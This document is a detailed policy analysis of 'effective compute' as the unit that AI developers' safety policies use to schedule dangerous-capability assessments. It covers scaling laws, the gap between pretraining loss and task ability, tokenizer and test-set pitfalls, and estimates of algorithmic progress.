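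This is the least demanding use of the unit because staff can test both models and don't have to predict how either would behave at a scale nobody has reached. But Anthropic measured effective compute on pretrained models, so a new model could be at 0.9x, within the limit, and still become more dangerous than the restricted one after better post-training.

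## Why scaling laws made compute look like a usable yardstick

Although the exact multiples remain unexplained, the developers had reason to think some multiple would work. A language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and models with lower loss are usually more capable. If danger rises in step with capability, each fixed multiple of compute should add only a limited amount of danger, so a company that tests once per multiple should not miss a large increase.

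There is strong evidence that loss falls as compute increases, fair evidence that general ability improves, and weak evidence that dangerous capabilities grow.

### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. When a model was the right size for its compute and had enough data, its loss followed a power law:

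loss = (C<sub>c</sub> ÷ C)<sup>0.050</sup>

C is the training compute, and C<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. The law held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, and the shape of the network made little difference.

Multiplying compute by *k* therefore multiplies the loss by *k*<sup>−0.050</sup>. For a fourfold increase the factor is 0.933, a fall of 6.7%. The exponent itself is slightly uncertain. A direct fit to the training runs gave 0.057, but those runs all processed text in batches of the same size, which wasted some compute. Correcting for the waste gave 0.050, while a calculation from the team's other fitted curves predicted 0.054. The choice makes only a modest difference to the three intervals:

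| Growth in compute | Fall in loss, exponent 0.050 | Fall in loss, exponent 0.057 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Fourfold | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Sixfold | 8.6% | 9.7% |

These falls look small. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5% (the geometric mean), and four times the compute raises that to only 15.5%. But the percentages are a poor guide to how much better the model becomes, because loss can never reach zero. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so there is a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the usual formula with the floor included:

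loss = floor + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. In this version, a fixed multiple of compute removes a fixed share of the loss above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.5, the loss is 2.0 and each fourfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. The loss then goes from 2.0 to 1.90, 1.82 and 1.76, falls of 5%, 4.2% and 3.5%. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that the distance from the floor was the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might bring a large improvement in quality. Smaller percentage falls in loss therefore do not mean smaller gains in ability.

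"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also estimated that its scaling law had to break down at about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, give or take a factor of ten. Even the top of that range is below the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the 2020 results alone gave no assurance that the law would hold for models trained with that much compute.

GPT-4 provided better evidence. Shortly after its training began, OpenAI used results from smaller models to predict its final loss on a body of internal code. The prediction came from a fitted curve that levels off at a minimum loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate, although some of the smaller models had used only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Even a thousandfold gap covers about five fourfold intervals, so predicting loss one interval ahead is easy by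 comparison.

OpenAI had the advantage of training the small models by the same method as the large one. The slope of a scaling law can differ between training methods, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description, not a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why their laws held, and that this made it difficult to know when to trust them.

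### What the Chinchilla results changed

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers had been using their compute inefficiently. Under Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule, a company with four times the compute should make its model 2.8 times larger and its dataset 1.5 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so the company should double both.

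They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on four times as much data. It did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier mistake to the team's reliance on the early part of training runs, which favoured large models that had seen little text.

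Two models trained with the same number of operations differed clearly in ability, so that number alone could not be used to space assessments. Effective compute would account for this difference by also counting the extra operations that the older recipe would have needed to match Chinchilla. The results also made compute more promising as a yardstick, because they removed much of the reason to expect the power law to break down early. Kaplan and colleagues had derived that breakdown from the slow growth of data under their own rule.

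But a company that had fitted its curve before 2022 would have had to refit it, and the new constants were also open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructs part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and challenges their reported confidence intervals.

Developers have since deliberately moved away from the Chinchilla recipe, which calls for roughly 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. A smaller model trained on far more text takes more compute to train to the same loss but is cheaper to run, so many companies prefer it. Small departures from the recipe hardly matter for a fourfold interval between assessments. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute. With larger departures, raw compute overstates how far a model has advanced.

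### From loss to general ability

On average, models with lower loss do better at almost everything. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike their training data, and loss on that text fell in parallel with loss on text like the training data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares models by the number of bits they need per character of text, a form of loss that does not depend on the choice of tokens. The models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as this number falls. When researchers keep the training text, the tokens and the network design fixed, models with the same loss perform equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size.

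OpenAI's researchers put great trust in this relation. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes one of the model's developers as saying that lower loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset.

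Dangerous capability assessments, however, test particular skills, which researchers have had much less success in predicting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that average scores usually follow smooth curves as models grow, while some individual tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. Individual tasks are hard to predict partly because average loss hides which tokens a model has become better at predicting. The paper proposes a neural network that uses the loss on each token instead. Over 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than the usual S-shaped curves based on average loss. A company that tracks only average loss therefore discards information it could use.

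The size of the prediction error depends on the task. In one experiment, researchers trained a "ladder" of small models with 1% of the compute of two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' loss on each task, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Their accuracy predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models on four multiple-choice tasks, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

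Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. This result concerns one family of curves, so some of the other cases may be predictable in another way. More seriously, they found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A curve that worked for the last model might fail for the next one because somebody changed a detail of the set-up.

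Training data is an obvious candidate for such a change. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports on models retrained from scratch with different data, designs and settings. Loss on one body of text still predicted loss on another through a power law, but the training data determined which power law. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute can perform differently on tasks if they learned from different data.

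All of this concerns pretrained models, but companies also post-train the models they release. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All 19 were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Ivanov measured their ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into one score. A simple formula based on the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

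At the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Ivanov did not know whether the result would carry over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a company that relied on loss alone would miss about half of the progress between its models.

### From general ability to danger

Anthropic knew when it wrote its 2023 policy that smooth progress on average could hide surprises, which is the main weakness of effective compute as a yardstick. The policy cites *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and other Anthropic staff, which calls this combination of smooth progress and surprises paradoxical. Hernandez had helped to introduce effective compute, and three co-authors, Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), had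 worked on the 2020 scaling law at OpenAI.

Ganguli and colleagues compared general abilities to the seasons and specific abilities to the weather, because a forecaster can be confident about the average temperature in July and still be wrong about next Tuesday. In one example, the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. If both were trained on the same amount of data, they were fewer than two fourfold steps in compute apart. In another, the share of programming problems solved by a set of Google models rose from 6% to 13% when the models roughly doubled in size, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase.

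These skills are harmless, and Ganguli and colleagues could only infer that harmful ones might behave the same way. But average loss would give little warning of a harmful skill. Suppose text about a dangerous technique makes up a thousandth of the test set, and a new model's loss on that text falls from 2.0 to 1.0. That is a huge improvement, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.001. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.02, twenty times as much, between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A company that added more of such text to its training data could cause this kind of improvement without seeing it in the average loss.

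Testers can also miss a skill because they didn't think to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues warned that a whole area of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to give the model an input that calls for it. So a company can rank its models correctly by general ability and still not know which dangerous skills the latest one has acquired.

People who favour loss as a measure concede that they don't know which capabilities a given loss will bring. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet (quoted by Davidmanheim in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's published losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which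 capabilities would appear at which level (quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### Whether a rough yardstick is good enough

A defender of the yardstick can accept most of these findings. A testing schedule does not have to forecast the next model's capabilities, because the assessment measures them. The schedule only has to keep the typical step between assessments small, and the safety buffer can cover the remaining error. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the same post on Don't Worry About the Vase, defends loss on similar practical grounds, as "a natural metric to track and create limits around". The post itself argues that the change in loss from one model to the next within a family matters most at first, so it matters little if the figures are not comparable between companies.

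The defence works reasonably well for a company that keeps its methods and data much the same and tests for skills that improve steadily. The ladder experiment gives a rough idea of the margin. In the earlier example of a sixfold buffer, test scores rose by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. At that rate, an error of 2 points in placing the alarm shrinks the buffer from sixfold to 5.2-fold, which still leaves room for a fourfold interval. An error of 6.9 points shrinks it to 3.7-fold, which is too small. The experiment's predictions spanned much more than one fourfold step, so errors over a single interval should be smaller. But those predictions were of scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests, which are probably easier to forecast than success at a long and dangerous task.

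The typical step can be a misleading guide to overshoot, which depends on the step in which a model crosses the threshold. A large step is more likely than a small one to contain the threshold because it covers a wider range of ability. Suppose nine steps in ten add one unit of a dangerous ability and the tenth adds five. The large step covers 5 of the 14 units, so a threshold placed at random has a 36% chance of falling inside it. A company that sized its buffer for the typical step would be unprepared in more than a third of cases.

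The defence fails completely when ability rises but loss stays the same. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work with McCandlish, still considers loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but now argues that it tends to give a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

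A schedule needs an upper bound on capability, because it has to limit how much more dangerous a model could have become since the last assessment. Ivanov gives an extreme example of why loss cannot provide one. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to some of the text it has to predict, so its loss is infinite, but there is no limit to how capable it could be at everything else.

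The OpenAI figures show the same problem in models that people used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (about 0.876) than o3 but scored only 137. A company that estimated effective compute from pretraining loss would have recorded an advance from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and practically none from GPT-4o to o3, even though o3 was the stronger model. A larger buffer would not have helped, because an effective-compute multiple that stays near one never triggers the next assessment, whether the interval is twofold, fourfold or sixfold.

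## Calculating a new model's effective-compute multiple

To apply a fourfold interval, a developer has to quantify how far its new model has advanced. Anthropic's policies define effective compute but don't explain how to calculate it. The scaling laws provide a calculation for pretrained models. The arithmetic is short, but the inputs are hard to choose because small differences in them can determine whether an assessment is due.

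### The steps

1. Choose a test set of text that none of the models saw in training.
2. Train a series of baseline models of increasing size by one fixed method, normally the method behind the last model assessed. Record each one's training compute and its loss on the test set.
3. Fit a curve to these points. It estimates the loss that the baseline method would reach with any amount of compute.
4. Measure the new model's loss on the same test set.
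5. Find the point on the curve with that loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.
6. Divide by the effective compute of the last model assessed.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this on a graph of capability against training compute, where a better method shifts the whole curve to the left.

The six steps don't use the new model's count of operations, so that count can be used to check the result. If the multiple is six and the new run used three times as many operations as the last one, better methods must account for the remaining factor of two. A remaining factor of twenty would be a reason to look for a mistake.

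When the fitted curve is a plain power law with exponent α, the compute that corresponds to a given loss is proportional to loss<sup>−1/α</sup>. The constant cancels in the division, which leaves

multiple = (old loss ÷ new loss)<sup>1/α</sup>

If the curve has a floor, the same steps give

multiple = ((old loss − floor) ÷ (new loss − floor))<sup>1/α</sup>

The two versions need different values of α because a curve that levels off at a floor must fall faster above it to fit the same points.

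*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a more detailed curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla. The curve has a floor, a term that shrinks as the model gets larger, and another that shrinks as the dataset grows. To measure progress, the paper introduces an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, which both grow exponentially over time. This suits a study of average progress across the field, but a company that wants a multiple for one model still has to reduce the curve to a single line by finding the best split between model size and data for each amount of compute.

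### How much a small error matters

With an exponent α of 0.05, 1/α is 20, so the plain formula raises the ratio of losses to the twentieth power. Suppose the last assessed model had a loss of 2.0 and the new one has 1.866, a fall of 6.7%. The table shows the multiple for several exponents.

| Exponent | Multiple | Due at a fourfold interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 0.050 | 4.0 | Only just |
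| 0.054 | 3.6 | No |
| 0.057 | 3.4 | No |
| 0.060 | 3.2 | No |

The 2020 scaling-law paper obtained the three middle values in different ways from a single research programme. Of the three, only the first would require a company that used it to start an assessment.

Errors in the measured loss grow in the same way. If the loss is 1% too high or too low, the multiple is off by a factor of 1.22, so a true fourfold advance could appear as anywhere from 3.3 to 4.9. An error of that size is easy to make, since the loss varied randomly between training runs in the 2020 experiments by about 0.02, which is 1% of a loss of 2.0.

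Scaling laws can therefore forecast loss well without giving an accurate effective-compute multiple. Arkil Patel, who studies how to predict performance on particular tasks, writes that loss extrapolates "with remarkable fidelity". But a forecaster predicts loss from compute, and the curve is so flat that a large error in compute barely changes the result. Calculating a multiple means inferring compute from loss, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. A forecast within 1% of the true loss would be a good one, yet the same 1% can move a model across the fourfold threshold.

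Leaving out the loss floor can also make the multiple too low. Suppose two baseline models have losses of 2.125 and 2.0, and the second used four times the compute of the first. The second is the last model assessed, and the new model has a loss of 1.9. If the floor is 1.5, the fourfold step between the baselines cut the distance to the floor by a fifth, from 0.625 to 0.5. The new model cuts it by another fifth, to 0.4, so its multiple is four. Staff who fitted a plain power law, with no floor, would compare total losses instead. The fourfold step cut the total loss by 5.9% and the new model cut it by only another 5%, so they would calculate a multiple of 3.2 and continue training.

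Training a third baseline with a quarter of the smallest one's compute would not help them much in choosing between the two curves. The curve with the floor predicts a loss of 2.28 for this model and the plain power law predicts 2.26, a gap about as large as the random variation between runs. They need a long series of baselines, preferably with several runs at each size.

### Reading beyond the largest baseline

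A new model nearly always has a lower loss than any of the baselines, so in step 5 the staff have to extend the curve past its last point. If the largest baseline is the last model assessed, they have to extend it only about fourfold in compute before the next assessment. They have to extend it much further if they keep the same baselines for years or train only small ones to save money.

If the company's models in the example above eventually reach a loss of 1.756, the curve with the floor gives them 64 times the reference model's effective compute, while the plain power law gives them about 20 times. Staff who agreed on both baselines but used different curves would disagree about whether two or three assessments had fallen due.

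The company can keep the extrapolation short by adopting the last assessed model's method as the new baseline, but this requires training a new series of models for every round. The gain from a new method may also change with scale, so results from a series of small models can be misleading.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, and the loss drops noticeably when they do. Comparing a half-trained model with finished baselines therefore makes it look less advanced than it is. Staff have to compare it with baselines at the same stage of training or allow for the drop still to come.

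### Differences in how models split text

Loss is an average over tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits text into. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* explains that different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so comparing these averages directly is unfair.

Suppose two models predict a 900-character passage equally well, each giving the whole passage the same probability *p*, with −ln *p* equal to 400. The first model splits the passage into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.0. The second splits it into 220, so its loss is 1.82. With an exponent of 0.05, that difference looks like a 6.7-fold advance in effective compute. The new tokenizer alone would have triggered an assessment at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though the model predicts text no better. A tokenizer that produced only 180 tokens would cause a more dangerous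 error, because it would raise the loss to 2.22 and hide a real eightfold advance.

The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) defines this measure as the average cross-entropy per character, using logarithms to base 2. For a model that works in tokens, the conversion is

bits per character = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ (number of characters × ln 2)

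Both models in the example then score 0.64. The conversion depends on assumptions about how a token model assigns probability to characters, but it removes the main distortion. A company that applies it to the new model also has to apply it to the baselines.

Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was not hard to adjust for, which is true for anyone who has the token counts. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, even a comparison between one company's models could be off by more than one assessment interval.

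Even after correcting for tokens, two companies' losses would still not be on the same scale. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Published losses can't be turned into multiples without a baseline curve either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished it plotted loss against training compute instead of date. An outsider can see that the loss fell from about 0.903 for GPT-4o to 0.876 for GPT-4.5, but has to guess the exponent. If the exponent is 0.05, this is a 1.8-fold advance, which would not have triggered an assessment under any of the three intervals. If it is 0.02, the advance is 4.6-fold, enough to trigger one under OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

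### Which text to test on

A new model rarely improves by the same amount on everything. Suppose its loss falls by 10% on code and by 4% on scientific papers, starting from the same level. With an exponent of 0.05 for both, its effective-compute multiple is 8.2 on code and 2.3 on science. If code and science count equally, the average loss falls by 7% and the overall multiple is 4.3, so an assessment is due. If code counts for 40% and science for 60%, the overall multiple is 3.8 and the company can wait. Averaging the two multiples instead of the losses also changes the result, giving 5.2 with equal weights.

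The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection to OpenAI's published losses, which were all measured on code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more on the test set than in general. Raschka likewise expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to put in the training data.

Ivanov tested whether this matters by measuring the losses of open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each combining three datasets. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and Ivanov's estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss hardly depended on which mixture was used. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, which is a good reason to mix several sources. These results suggest that the choice of text matters little for broad trends. It could still matter for a single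 model near the fourfold line, where a difference of half a percentage point in the average loss can change the decision.

Extra skill at code matters a great deal for cyberattacks and automated AI research, and much less for biological weapons, so it isn't simply a bias to remove. A company that assesses all three dangers could calculate a multiple for each and test when any of them reached four. It would have to run more assessments, but averaging would no longer hide progress in one area.

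The test text must also be new to the models. If the new model has memorised 2% of the test set, its loss on that part is close to zero, so its average loss falls by about 2% and its multiple rises by a factor of 1.5. This error only makes the company test earlier than it needs to. But if the last assessed model had memorised the text and the new one had not, the new model would look less advanced than it is, and the company would test too late.

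Ivanov avoided the problem by using only text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. A company can do the same by keeping its baseline models and running them again on fresh text, which takes little compute because measuring loss only requires running a model. Private text is another solution, and OpenAI used a held-out part of its own codebase, but private collections may be small. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI acknowledged the small size of its test set. It also notes that Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which the post doubts but does not rule out.

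A company that wanted to delay an assessment could also make its model's loss worse on purpose. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

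### Using task scores instead of loss

Since loss is only loosely related to dangerous skills, a company might prefer to calculate the multiple from scores on relevant tasks. The steps stay the same, except that the company fits a curve of score against compute instead of loss against compute. A higher multiple then means the model does better at something the assessors care about.

The drawback is more noise. Stein-Perlman writes in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that nobody has direct access to effective compute and that inferring it from benchmarks is noisy. Suppose a test has 200 questions, scores rise by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, and the new model scores 60% where the last one scored 40%. The estimated gain is two doublings, or fourfold. Chance alone gives the difference between the scores a standard error of about 5 points, which is half a doubling.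 If a model is truly fourfold ahead, the estimate will therefore fall outside the range from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold about one time in three. Adding questions would reduce the noise, but it would not help once models get nearly all of them right.

The slope of the curve is uncertain too. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates it from exams that both people and models have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation of human scores, with what the post describes as a guess of 10 to 32 times the effective compute. Its final estimate is one standard deviation per tenfold increase, "with big error bars". If a new model improves on an earlier one by half a standard deviation, it has 3.2 times the earlier model's effective compute under the tenfold figure and 5.6 times under the 32-fold figure. The estimate is also slightly circular for this purpose,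 because it starts from a guess at GPT-4's effective compute.

Loss and task scores can also diverge over time. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a May 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, guesses that better algorithms had recently been multiplying effective compute by somewhat less than 3 each year as measured by pretraining loss, but by about 4.5 as measured by overall performance. The post attributes the gap partly to developers focusing less on loss and more on reinforcement learning and better data. At these rates, a company that held its training compute constant for a year would stay within a fourfold interval as measured by loss but exceed it as measured by overall performance.

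Neither measure is clearly better for setting a schedule. Loss is precise, and a company can track it throughout a training run, but it can fail to reflect the improvements that matter most. Scores reflect more of those improvements but need a wider margin for error. A cautious company could calculate the multiple from each measure and act on the higher result.

### Anthropic's definition in 2024 and 2025

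Of the three companies, Anthropic gave the most detailed definition, in the policy it adopted in October 2024. It defined an effective-compute increase of K as an improvement "from a pretrained model on relevant task(s)" equal to that from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on "a weighted aggregation of datasets relevant to our Capability Thresholds", and named coding and science as examples.

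Weighted loss was a better measure than average loss. In the earlier example, a model's loss on text about a dangerous technique halved from 2.0 to 1.0 and the average barely moved. If the weighting gives such text a tenth of the total, the weighted average falls by 5%, which at an exponent of 0.05 gives a multiple of 2.8. That would not trigger a fourfold interval by itself, but it would cover much of it. Coding and science are far broader than any one technique, however, so in practice much of the dilution would remain.

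Anthropic left most of the other choices open, including which model was the baseline, how much each dataset would count, and whether it would combine the losses or the multiples. It was also unclear whether the measure was a loss or a score. The trigger's wording, "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", sounds like task scores, while a weighted set of datasets tracked during pretraining sounds like loss.

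Anthropic called the method for calculating effective compute "an open research question", said that it would explore different possibilities, and warned that it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. It kept the same wording in the May 2025 version, twenty months after it had first promised to test at every fourfold increase. Admitting the uncertainty was better than claiming false precision, but Anthropic had made a firm commitment in a unit that it had not yet settled how to measure. Outsiders therefore could not have shown that a model reported at 3.6 times the effective compute was really at 4.1 times, past the threshold for testing.

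The new definition was also narrower. The 2023 definition counted improvements to both pretraining and fine-tuning methods, but from 2024 the definition referred only to a pretrained model. When Stein-Perlman quoted Anthropic's summary of the change, he inserted "excluding post-training" after the fourfold figure.

The rest of the policy supports his reading. Anthropic put fine-tuning and other elicitation methods under a separate trigger, which it measured in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. It said research on a combined metric was ongoing.

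The change may have made little practical difference, since the 2023 policy had suggested measuring effective compute by loss, which cannot reflect better fine-tuning. The 2024 wording made the definition match the measurement. But under the old wording, a critic could have objected if Anthropic had left a large gain from fine-tuning out of its fourfold count, whereas the company could now reply that the definition excluded such gains.

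Elsewhere in the same 2024 policy, Anthropic still counted post-training. One of the policy's capability thresholds concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, and to define normal progress the company estimated how fast "effective training compute" grew between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for post-training enhancements to get about 35-fold a year. Without post-training, growth is about 12-fold a year. A fourfold increase takes 4.7 months at the first rate and 6.7 months at the second, so leaving out post-training moves the average fourfold increase from before the policy's six-month deadline to after it.

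## Why algorithmic gains do not reduce to one number

Anthropic's 35-fold estimate included a yearly factor of 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency, which matches an influential study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Later studies have put the yearly gain between about 1.6-fold and 20-fold. Part of this spread comes from thin data, but the rest would remain even with perfect data, because a better method saves more compute in some training runs than in others, and because the yearly figure combines improvements that work in different ways.

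### Estimating what compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They take models with known release dates, training compute and performance, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute can explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed effect of compute, therefore affects the estimate of algorithmic progress.

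The simplest way to measure algorithmic gains, as Epoch AI describes it, is to pick a level of performance and see how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models reach any given level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

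The alternative is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and time. The 2024 study did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a yearly gain of 2.8-fold (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Growth in compute contributed even more to the improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

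The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any date, which is plainly false. Anson Ho, who led the study, later wrote for Epoch AI that this objection was potentially devastating because the true rate might be up to nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

### A sixfold yearly gain, give or take a great deal

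Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by benchmark scores instead of loss. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since no benchmark is useful for both weak and strong models, they gave each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted these numbers to the scores:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

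Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit puts all the models on one scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

They then split each model's ability into a part due to compute and a part due to the training recipe:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

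The constant k measures how much ability a model gains from more compute under an unchanged recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about sixfold.

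| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% range) | Months to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 6 |

The choice of model family affects the estimate in two ways. Using a low k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to b, and it also makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. If a company kept its training compute constant and tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, it would need an assessment after a year by the Llama 2 figure and after half a year by the Llama 3.1 figure.

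In the later Epoch AI post, Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess also covers post-training. Ho thought it safe to say only that efficiency improves several-fold a year.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Both formulas assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues called this assumption the most important shortcoming of their approach, but did not have enough data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models themselves.

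Researchers started with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and varied one feature at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters). They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by less than a factor of ten, and the saving hardly changed with scale.

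The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger run. Extending the two curves gave a reduction of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, which also helps more in large runs, contributed another factor of 3.7, and the smaller improvements contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains came to about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for the same period. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total might be only 20-fold.

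The experiments are good evidence that some savings grow with scale, but the 352-fold figure is a rough extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the paper extends its curves across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Some earlier studies found that changing the design or the optimizer barely altered the slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore goes too far in treating it as conclusively shown that progress has favoured large scales.

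### One model, several multiples

Even a moderate dependence of algorithmic gains on scale makes effective compute a problematic unit. For example, a new method might save a factor of 2 in compute in a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations and a factor of 10 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>, with the savings rising steadily in between.

| Run by the new method | Saving | Compute the old method would need |
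|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 2x | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.5x | 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.6x | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10x | 10<sup>26</sup> |

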